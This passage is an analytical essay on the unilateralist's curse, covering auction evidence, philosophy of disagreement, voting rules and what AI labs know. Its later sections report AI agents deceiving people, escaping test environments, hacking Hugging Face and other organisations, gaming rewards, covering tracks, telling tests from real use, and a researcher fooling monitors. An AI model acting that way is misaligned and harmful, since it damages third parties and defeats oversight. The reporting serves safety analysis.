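People who had taken part in at least two earlier sessions did much better. In auctions with seven bidders and signals that could be off by up to $18, the less informed among them made about $0.50 per win and the insiders about $3.25. In similar auctions without an insider, the winners made about $2.25. Experienced bidders had learned to avoid most losses, but knowing less still put them at a disadvantage.

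Other people's evidence can help moderately experienced bidders too. Kagel and Levin ran an earlier experiment without an insider, in which every participant had bid in at least one previous session. They announced the lowest signal to everyone before the bidding. In groups of six or seven, this cut the seller's revenue by an average of $1.79 per auction, although theory predicts that it would raise revenue if bidders were rational. Kagel and Levin think the announcement moved the most optimistic bidder's estimate closer to the true value.

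Oil companies seem to have behaved more like the experienced bidders. *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter, 1988) compares "neighbours", which owned a tract next to the one for sale, with all other bidders. The neighbours had drilled close by, while the others had to rely on seismic surveys and what they could observe of production next door. At least one neighbour bid in 83% of the auctions, and at least one non-neighbour bid in 68%, even though any number of firms could have bid as non-neighbours. When neighbours bid, they won 62% of the time.

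*Bidding behaviour in OCS drainage auctions* (Hendricks and Porter, 1993) extended the profit figures to leases sold between 1959 and 1973. Amounts are in millions of 1972 dollars.

| Winner | Tracts won | Average net profit per tract | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 75 | 5.03 | 2.41 |
| Non-neighbour, all cases | 49 | 0.99 | 2.46 |
| Non-neighbour, where a neighbour also bid | 37 | 1.91 | 3.24 |
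| Non-neighbour, where no neighbour bid | 12 | −1.85 | 0.93 |

Non-neighbours roughly broke even overall, but they lost money on the tracts that no neighbour had wanted, which were available partly because better-informed firms had judged them poor. The profit figures are imprecise, and the gap between $5.03 million and $0.99 million could be due to chance. The average loss of $1.85 million is about two standard errors from zero but rests on only twelve tracts. The bids are firmer evidence. Hendricks and Porter found that the neighbours' bidding decisions accounted for 64% of the variation in profits, while those of non-neighbours accounted for 15% and added almost nothing to what could be learned from the neighbours' bids.

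If the less informed firms never bid, a neighbour could win a valuable tract at the minimum price, so one of them could profit by bidding slightly more. In the theory that Hendricks and Porter tested, the less informed firms bid just often enough, and cautiously enough, to break even on average. The profit figures fit this prediction. Noisy information therefore need not lead to reckless action, at least among firms that have reason to know their information is poor.

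### How far AI labs resemble oil companies

Oil companies and AI labs both have to estimate a value that is largely the same for everyone, and some have evidence that others lack. A less informed actor in either industry that finds an untouched opportunity should wonder why better-informed ones have left it alone. The comparison is weaker for learning from mistakes.

An oil company that overpays loses its own money and finds out when it drills. Kagel and Levin's bidders also saw the item's true value after every auction, and in one series 40% of the inexperienced bidders went bankrupt and had to drop out. In both cases, overconfident bidders are weeded out or learn caution. A lab that underestimates a catastrophic risk may get no warning until the harm has occurred, and most of that harm would fall on other people. Years of releases without a catastrophe would not correct its estimate, because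 a small risk usually produces the same record as no risk.

Even oil companies may have learned slowly. Kagel and Levin point out that staff often move on before anyone knows how their bids turned out, and that a firm may be reluctant to admit that its highly paid geologists' estimates are very imprecise. They also repeat a story from a geologist at a major oil company, whose bidding department began to bid lower relative to the geologists' estimates. The company then won very few auctions, so the geologists, who wanted to drill, raised their estimates. This is only an anecdote, but a lab's management could face the same problem if it discounted reports from a team that wanted to release its model.

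A bidder that doubts its estimate can offer less for the tract, and it loses nothing if the bid is too low. A lab can limit its risk by releasing a system in stages, but some steps can't be taken gradually. An auction also has only one winner, while several labs can each take a dangerous step.

Finally, bidders pursue their own profit, whereas the actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model care only about the common good. Labs probably fall between the two, and this can change which of them is most likely to act. Suppose a lab with a sigma of 1 takes its estimate at face value but adds a private gain worth 1 on the same scale as V*. When V* = −2, it takes the step 15.9% of the time, as often as a lab with twice its noise and no private gain. If the private gain is worth 1.5, it does so 30.9% of the time, more often than a lab with a sigma of 3 and no private gain.

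## When should an actor defer, and to whom?

An actor can defer by adopting another actor's belief, or by keeping its own belief and letting another actor decide. If the actors know for certain who is best informed, they should use that actor's estimate. They seldom know this, and when they don't, a majority vote is much safer than choosing one actor to trust.

### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between *epistemic peers*, who are equally likely to be right about the question. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", which holds that someone who disagrees with a peer should think the peer just as likely to be right. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right each time they disagreed, then after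 many disagreements he could conclude, from the disagreements alone, that he was the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, even if that friend really is the better judge.

An example from another philosopher, David Christensen, seems to count against equal weight. Two friends divide a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first can surely be confident that the second is wrong. Elga replies that people should go by how reliable they would have expected each person to be *in those circumstances*, before working on the disputed question. Most people would expect an absurd-looking answer to be wrong, so the first friend can still be confident. By the same test, a lab shouldn't judge a rival less reliable merely because the rival reached the opposite conclusion about a risk. It needs an independent reason, such as knowing that the rival ran fewer tests.

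Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that whoever has read the shared evidence correctly may keep their view despite disagreement. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, defends a more moderate "Total Evidence View", which takes account of both the original evidence and other people's judgments of it. He objects that under the equal weight view, two people who have both misread the evidence could become reasonable just by splitting the difference. He also describes two people with the same evidence for a hypothesis, one 70% confident and the other slightly less, who each accept that the other's confidence is reasonable. Kelly sees no reason why either should change their confidence. To insist that they must, a defender of the equal weight view would have to claim that any body of evidence justifies only one exact level of confidence.

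Another problem with the equal weight view is that many philosophers reject it, so anyone who believes it should become less confident in it (Weatherson 2013, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*).

Kelly's position is hard to fault as an account of what the evidence supports, but it gives little guidance during a dispute, when both sides think they have read the evidence correctly. Elga's test is easier to apply because it doesn't require anyone to settle the dispute first. The examples for both involve peers who have the same evidence, so neither deals directly with AI labs, which usually have different evidence.

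### More information or better judgment

Elga notes that someone who trusts a weather forecaster completely defers to both her information and her judgment. The philosopher Ned Hall draws a similar distinction between a "database expert", who has more data, and an "analyst expert", who is better at working out what data mean. A forecaster may have excellent data but misread them because she is drunk, or she may reason well but not know that somebody has been secretly seeding the clouds.

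In the second case, the person seeding the clouds shouldn't adopt the forecaster's 5% chance of rain. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga writes the two kinds of deference as follows, where P is the person's own probability, P′ is the advisor's, H is the claim in question and X is whatever the person knows that the advisor doesn't:

Deferring to information and judgment: P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

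Deferring to judgment alone: P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

A lab's main advantage over a good forecaster is that it has more information, but the forecaster has better judgment. Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record puts the chance that a new system is dangerous at 2%. The lab has an unpublished test result that the forecaster would consider five times as likely if the system were dangerous than if it were safe. If the lab defers to the forecaster's judgment, it should use the result to update the 2% estimate to 9.3%. But unless the lab shows the forecaster the result, it has to guess this ratio.

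If a lab announces only that it considers a system safe, a forecaster can't separate the lab's test results from its interpretation of them. A forecaster who trusts the lab's data but not its judgment therefore needs to see the data.

### Replacing one's own view, or adding to it

An *epistemic superior* is someone more likely than oneself to be right. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that a superior's belief should replace one's own reasons rather than just be weighed against them. She relies on an argument by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz about an investor deciding whether to sell shares. The investor knows only that a financial expert makes fewer mistakes than he does. If he sometimes overrules her, he will do worse in those cases than if he followed her, so he should always follow her.

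Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that replacement is often right but thinks Raz's argument can't establish it for beliefs. The investor must sell or not sell, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, the other person 70%, and their errors are independent. If the other person always believes the expert, he has a false belief 10% of the time. If he instead suspends judgment whenever they disagree, he has a false belief 3% of the time but no belief 34% of the time.

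Keren adds that Raz's argument works for actions only under certain assumptions about how bad mistakes are, for instance that both kinds are equally bad. A dangerous step in AI violates that assumption. With the same two judges, requiring both to approve would cut the chance of taking a harmful step from 10% to 3%, but would raise the chance of missing a good one from 10% to 37%. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the harm would be catastrophic. A lab that defers to a better judge's warnings may therefore still want to require its own approval as a second safeguard.

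Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, also rejects replacement. She argues that we should treat experts as advisors and weigh their testimony with our other evidence, as a jury does when it hears experts from both sides. People who have set aside their own evidence have no way to notice when an authority's claim is outrageous, and no way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other. If they later lose faith in the authority, they have little else to go on. Lackey also points out that following an expert except when the advice is highly doubtful should produce a better record than following the expert every time.

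*Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith* (Dougherty, 2014) illustrates one way to weigh an expert's opinion against one's own. Maria, an expert, is 80% confident that a claim is true, and a less expert person is 90% confident. If Maria's opinion deserves twice the weight, the less expert person's new confidence should be (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, or 83.3%. Dougherty thinks people have reason to set their own reasoning aside entirely only if they are certain it is worthless, or if the expert is so much better placed that forming their own opinion isn't worth the effort.

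*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that replacement also has a problem when people already share the authority's belief, perhaps even for the same reasons. In the earlier example, when the 90% judge and the 70% judge agree, they have about a 95% chance of being right. Somebody who replaced his own view with the expert's would be only 90% confident.

For AI labs, treating an expert's view as strong evidence seems a better policy than replacing their own judgment with it. It works in nearly every case where replacement does, and it still lets a lab notice an expert's obvious mistake. It is also easier to justify to others. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, argues that only a weaker form of deference than Zagzebski's is appropriate in court, or wherever reliance on experts can be publicly justified. Decisions about frontier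 AI affect people who have good reason to ask for such a justification.

### Complying without agreeing

An actor can defer in action without changing its beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". A lab can hold back a release because the group has decided against it, while still believing that the release would be safe.

A decision can give somebody a reason to act that a belief can't. Keren uses the example of a law that requires everyone to drive on the left, which creates a duty nobody had before. An expert on facts, by contrast, can only pass on existing good reasons for belief. Like the law, a group's decision to wait could give a lab a reason to wait even if the lab thinks the group has misjudged the risk, since each lab benefits when the others keep to the agreement.

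The case for deferring to a vote depends on the others deferring too. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and that excluding it might encourage compliance. But excluding it wouldn't stop it from going ahead.

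Independent beliefs also improve a group's decisions. If everyone adopts the same colleague's opinion before a vote, the vote is no more reliable than that colleague.

### Choosing a rule when reliability is uneven

Suppose five actors each estimate the value of a step whose true value is −2. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for one actor, 1 for three actors and 3 for the last. Each actor accepts its own estimate without adjusting it.

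| Rule | Chance that the harmful step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each actor follows its own estimate | 30.2% |
| The noisiest actor decides, mistaken for the best informed | 25.2% |
| An actor chosen at random decides | 6.4% |
| Plain average of the estimates | 0.21% |
| Simple majority vote | 0.04% |
| The best-informed actor decides | 0.003% |
| Precision-weighted pooling | less than 0.00001% |

For every rule except the first, the chance of missing an equally good step (value +2) is the same as the figure in the table.

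Letting the best-informed actor decide is more than ten times as safe as voting, but only if the group identifies that actor correctly. Deferring to the noisiest actor by mistake is almost as dangerous as having no rule. If the group might confuse the best-informed actor with one whose sigma is 1, it has to be more than 98% sure of its choice for deferring to be safer than voting. If it might choose the noisiest actor instead, it has to be more than 99.8% sure.

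Voting also does better here than the plain average, because a large overestimate from the noisiest actor can raise the average above zero. A vote is wrong only if at least three actors make the same mistake.

The advantage of voting shrinks for less harmful steps. If the true value is −1, the best-informed actor errs 2.3% of the time and the majority 3.1%. For deferring to do better than voting, the group then has to be only about 94% sure that it has picked the best-informed actor and not one whose sigma is 1.

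Shared errors weaken voting more seriously. If the three actors with a sigma of 1 always made the same error, they would vote as a bloc, and the chance of taking the original harmful step (value −2) would rise from 0.04% to 2.3%. Voting also works less well when most voters are poorly informed. With one actor of sigma 0.5 and four of sigma 3, the majority takes that step 5.2% of the time. This is still far better than letting each actor follow its own estimate, but the four noisy actors regularly outvote the one that knows most.

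### When a voter should abstain

Poorly informed voters can avoid that problem by abstaining. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) showed that an uninformed voter may do best to abstain even if voting takes no time, money or effort and the voter slightly prefers one side.

Suppose three people want the right answer to a yes-or-no question. One knows it, and the other two can only guess. If all three vote, the majority is wrong whenever both guesses are wrong, which happens 25% of the time. If the two guessers abstain, the group is always right. A guesser's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and since one of those two is the informed voter, the guesser can only confirm the right answer or overturn it.

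Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey tested this theory in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2010). They varied how many votes automatically went to one side regardless of the truth. With no such votes and both answers equally likely, uninformed participants mostly abstained. When one side had automatic votes, uninformed participants tended to vote for the other, which cancelled out some of those votes and left more of the decision to informed voters. They didn't compensate fully, but the overall results were close to the theory's predictions.

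In the group with four noisy actors, if all four abstained, the chance of a wrongful step would fall from 5.2% to 0.003%. But abstention doesn't always help. If only the noisiest actor in the original group of five abstains, and a coin toss settles any tie, the chance of error rises from 0.04% to about 0.08%, because that actor is still right about three quarters of the time and so breaks ties better than a coin. Participants in the experiments also knew whether they were informed, whereas a lab may wrongly believe that it is. Such a lab won't abstain, and if the others abstain in its favour, it alone controls the decision.

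### Learning from others' restraint

An actor can also learn from the fact that nobody else has gone ahead. Another paper by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), studies a jury that can convict only if all its members agree. The same mathematics applies to the unilateralist's curse, because a step is avoided only if every actor holds back.

Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or harmful, and any one of 15 actors can take it. Each actor receives a private signal of which it is, and each signal is right 75% of the time. An actor with a good signal affects the outcome only if the other 14 hold back. If the others are following their signals, they all hold back only when all 14 signals are bad, so the actor should hold back too. But if every actor reasons this way and never acts, the others' inaction gives no information about their signals, and a good signal is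 worth following.

The actors can resolve this by acting on a good sign only some of the time. Let x be that probability. An actor with a good sign is indifferent between acting and holding back when

0.75(1 − 0.75x)^14 = 0.25(1 − 0.25x)^14

The left side is the chance, if the step is good, that an actor sees a good sign and all 14 others hold back. The right side is the same chance if the step is harmful. The solution is x = 0.145, so each actor who sees a good sign goes ahead about 15% of the time.

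Somebody then takes a harmful step 42.6% of the time, compared with 98.7% if everyone follows their own sign. The rate stays close to 42% however many actors join, instead of approaching 100%. But the group also misses 17.7% of good steps. Averaged over good and harmful steps, the 15 actors are wrong 30% of the time, compared with 25% for one actor deciding alone. A majority vote would be wrong only 1.7% of the time.

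If the actors go ahead only when they are at least 70% confident that a step is good, the chance of a harmful step falls to 12.4%, but they miss 66.9% of good steps. Reasoning carefully about other people's silence is therefore a poor substitute for asking them what they think.

People partly reason this way in practice. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that individual jurors responded to the unanimity rule much as the theory predicts, but the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well.

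An actor should give more weight to restraint by a better-informed actor, as with the oil leases that no neighbour wanted. Suppose a late entrant's sign is right 60% of the time, and it knows that an established lab, whose sign is right 90% of the time, would have gone ahead if that sign had been good. If the lab has held back, the late entrant should estimate that a step that looks good to it has only about a 14% chance of being good. This inference fails if the lab never considered the step or held back for another reason, such as a shortage of computing power.

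### Does deference silence a well-informed minority?

Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US involvement in the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom their contemporaries opposed.

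*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay written after their paper, builds on this concession. It adds examples such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that lone action already meets plenty of resistance because people tend to conform and stay loyal to their group, and institutions punish dissent. A general principle of conformity would add to these pressures. The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but claims that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone contribute little to them. It recommends arguing about specific harms instead of adopting a general principle.

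Bostrom and colleagues had already answered part of this argument in their 2016 paper. They suggest that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that even if lone action has done more good than harm overall, this may be because it offset excessive deference to authority. Where that deference has weakened, as they think it has in science, the curse could now do more damage. Nobody has a representative list of lone actions and their results, so the historical examples can't settle the matter.

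Their other reply is that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported the leak. This reply is less convincing when information is unequal. Outsiders couldn't judge the documents without reading them, and the dispute was over whether they should be allowed to. An AI lab would face the same problem if it wanted outside opinions on a discovery that was dangerous to reveal.

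Ellsberg's case also differs from the model because, as one reader of the essay pointed out, many of the people who chose not to leak the papers had taken part in the actions the papers revealed. Their opposition may therefore have reflected their own interests more than an honest estimate of the common good. They had access to the same documents as Ellsberg, so he had no obvious advantage in information. His case is a good reason to check whether the voters have a stake in the outcome, but it doesn't show that someone who disagrees with equally informed and impartial colleagues should ignore them.

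A well-informed minority can still lose a fair vote. This does harm when one lab correctly sees that a step is good and the others block it. With the original five actors and a step worth +2, that happens about 0.04% of the time. With one well-informed actor and four noisy ones, it happens 5.2% of the time, which gives the well-informed lab a strong reason to show the others its evidence before they vote. If one lab instead knows that a step is dangerous and the others vote for it, the vote does no additional harm, because any one of them would have gone ahead without a vote.

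## What do frontier labs know that others do not, and how much does it say about catastrophic risk?

A frontier lab knows far more than anyone else about its own current models. But catastrophic risk depends mostly on models that nobody has built yet, and the lab's advantage in predicting those is much smaller. Its evidence also helps only if somebody at the lab has looked at it, and in 2026 some labs took months to do so.

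### What labs keep to themselves

A lab's newest model is probably its most valuable internal evidence, because staff can use it for weeks or months before the public sees it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Labs also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety filters and so show more clearly what the models can do.

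Delaney and colleagues think the gap between internal and public models could widen, because a company may not want to release a model that would speed up its competitors' research. Some models are never released, including the one that was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face described below. CyberScoop reports that this model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, but that OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be persistent and to work with other agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Only a few staff used it. An outsider who knew the public model well could still have known little about the unreleased one.

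Labs also know how they trained their models and what behaviour the training rewarded, while users see only how the finished model behaves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their intended tools didn't work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but broke into the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

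Labs can also read a model's raw reasoning. Before answering, modern models work through a problem in a text called a *chain of thought*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company has hidden this text from users since it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI feared that showing users the chain of thought would create pressure to make it look good, which would make it less useful for spotting bad intentions in the model. A secondary reason was to prevent competitors from copying the model.

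Finally, labs hold logs of what their models have done and know how their staff use and monitor them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that outsiders would need, such as how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Some of these facts may be unclear even to the lab. Outside researchers estimated that only 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

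Labs have some good reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues note that disclosure could reveal research strategy to competitors, or help people and misaligned models evade safeguards. It could also embarrass the company, but that is a weaker reason for secrecy. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Laws in California and New York already require reports on the risks of internal use, and the EU's code of practice has similar provisions. But Delaney and colleagues note that companies still have a lot of discretion over what these reports contain.

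### METR's inspection of four companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI, has had unusually broad access to this evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. Each company also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

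METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which gave METR more independence than in earlier arrangements.

The companies had other protections. Any of them could have left the project without public notice before approving the use of its own information, so the four that stayed may not be typical. They could also redact or anonymize facts. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, it left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits omitting some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore good evidence about the industry but little help in deciding which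 lab to trust most.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and summarised the findings in its *Progress Report* (2026).

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. When success was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

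METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents, with agents escaping from test environments, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks.

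A model's opportunity to misbehave depends partly on company monitoring, which had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also had access to his notes. Models in early 2026 had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do what Rein did.

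METR judged that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR relied on the companies' accounts of how their models worked and how they had trained them, so it could not have reached this conclusion from public evidence. It expected the conclusion to become outdated quickly, and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

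### What the labs knew in 2026, and when

Later in 2026, four labs disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The dates show how long some of the labs took to discover the break-ins.

| Lab | Break-ins | Lab finds out | Lab's public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
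| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google | May | Unclear | By early October |

OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them pass their tests. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents compromised parts of the platform's systems between 11 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July.

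Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. Willison (2026) describes what followed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk by OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI found an intrusion in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then, days after Hugging Face had announced the attack, that the attackers were its own agents.

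OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected system offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

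The unilateralist's curse model assigns each actor a single estimate, as if everyone in a lab knew the same things. Eight weeks before the public disclosure, one team at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but the people with the authority to act on them had not.

Anthropic's case was different because neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by the time of its announcement had detected the break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. The models broke into three real organisations while trying to complete their exercises. The most serious break-in exposed several hundred rows of data.

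Anthropic says it began reviewing its own records on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. It then urged other labs to carry out similar reviews.

Meta's disclosure came six days after Anthropic's. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, and *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls the company's statement brief and vague. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites one unnamed source who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Google later confirmed that a Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to Willison (2026). The timing suggests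 that Meta and Google may also have gone back through their logs after the first disclosures, but doesn't prove it.

Another possible explanation is that Irregular found several of the cases. It had worked with Meta and Google on the tests in question, and Willison also links it to a similar incident at OpenAI. If so, the labs shared a weak point, and Shapley and Grofman's advice to treat judges who make the same mistakes as a single bloc would apply. If four labs had each reported no break-ins in June, their reports would have looked like four independent assurances, even though all four labs had relied partly on the same contractor.

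### Holding evidence and examining it

A lab with huge logs can learn more from a competitor's disclosure than from another year of data. Anthropic had the evidence of its break-ins for about three months before anybody recognised it. The incidents involved only 6 of the 141,006 test runs that it later reviewed. If staff had read 1,000 of those runs at random, they would have had a 4.2% chance of finding any of the six, and they would have needed to read about 15,400 for an even chance. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic knew what to look for and found all six within two days.

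Labs now depend on AI to read these logs. OpenAI invited METR to investigate its agents, about 1,200 of which had worked together to cheat on the tests. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because reading everything by hand was "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They found the model unreliable at the task. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

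OpenAI had also asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With the logs alone, investigators can establish what an agent did but may not learn why its training led it to do so.

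OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. They had switched these safeguards off during the tests to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason, but switching them off left the labs with weaker safeguards on the models whose abilities they were still trying to establish.

Even careful testing can mislead. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A lab that has run thousands of tests may then believe its estimate is more precise than it is, which, as with the overconfident bidder, is worse than knowing the estimate is noisy.

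### How much does knowing the present help?

An estimate of catastrophic risk has two sources of error. The estimator may be wrong about today's models, and may also be wrong about how later models will differ from them. Suppose outsiders' error about the present has a variance of 1 and the lab's has a variance of 0, so the lab knows its current models perfectly. Both then have to extrapolate to future models, which adds an error with a variance of 4. The total variance is 5 for outsiders and 4 for the lab. If their errors are independent, the lab's share of the weight is

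(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/5) = 56%

A lab with perfect knowledge of the present therefore gets only slightly more than half the weight. If e is the variance of the extrapolation error, the lab's weight is (1 + e)/(1 + 2e), which falls towards one half as e grows. The table shows this weight and the chance that a lab or an outsider, acting alone, would approve a harmful step with a true value of −2.

| Extrapolation variance | Lab's weight | Lab wrongly approves | Outsider wrongly approves |
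|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 0.003% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 67% | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 56% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| 9 | 53% | 25.2% | 26.4% |

When extrapolation is easy, inside knowledge cuts a lab's error rate by a factor of more than a thousand. When extrapolation is harder, with a variance of 4, inside knowledge cuts the error rate by only about a seventh. It may therefore be reasonable to defer almost completely to a lab on whether its current model can break into a bank, but hardly more to the lab than to outsiders on what a model three generations later might do.

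The 56% figure assumes that the lab and the outsiders make independent mistakes about the future. They may well make the same ones, since they read much of the same research. The more error they share, the less the outsiders' estimate adds, so the lab's weight rises even as the pooled estimate becomes less accurate. If half of the extrapolation variance is common to both, the lab's weight rises to 60%, and the variance of the pooled estimate rises from 2.2 to 3.2. If all of it is common, the outsiders have the same error as the lab plus another of their own, so the lab gets 100% of the weight and the pooled variance is 4.

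A lab with an unreleased model also has a shorter period to extrapolate over. Suppose the variance of 4 builds up evenly over two years. A lead of six weeks, as with Mythos Preview, would raise the lab's weight from 56% to 57%. The six months that OpenAI had with GPT-4 would raise it to about 63%. If unexamined logs left the lab with a variance of 0.5 about its own current models, its weight would fall from 56% to 53%.

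Skill at extrapolation could matter more than any of this. If an outsider's extrapolation error had a variance of 2 instead of 4, their total variance would be 3, and they would get 57% of the weight despite knowing less about current models.

All these variances are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. People who disagree about whether current evidence applies to later models are in effect disagreeing about the size of e.

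### Does evidence about today's models carry over to later ones?

Of the three models involved in Anthropic's incidents, the oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real system but continued its attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, and that it gives "cautious optimism" that better monitoring and further alignment work can overcome this type of risk. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. If each generation is safer than the last, a lab could reasonably expect the next one to be safer too.

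Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated incidents. Each model faced a different exercise, so the differences in behaviour may have had little to do with the models' ages.

METR's report is somewhat better evidence that findings carry over. In early 2026, it found that agents overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July for the same kind of reason, so METR had identified the likely motive months in advance. The report also correctly forecast that rogue activity would become more capable, but that forecast was too general to show how well anyone could have predicted an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents.

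Pachocki gives the most detailed argument for doubting that current evidence generalises. He writes that AI developers grow their systems more than they design them, and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. As models become more capable, they encounter situations further from those in their training, and the values they learned may not carry over. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when they will carry over, and Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

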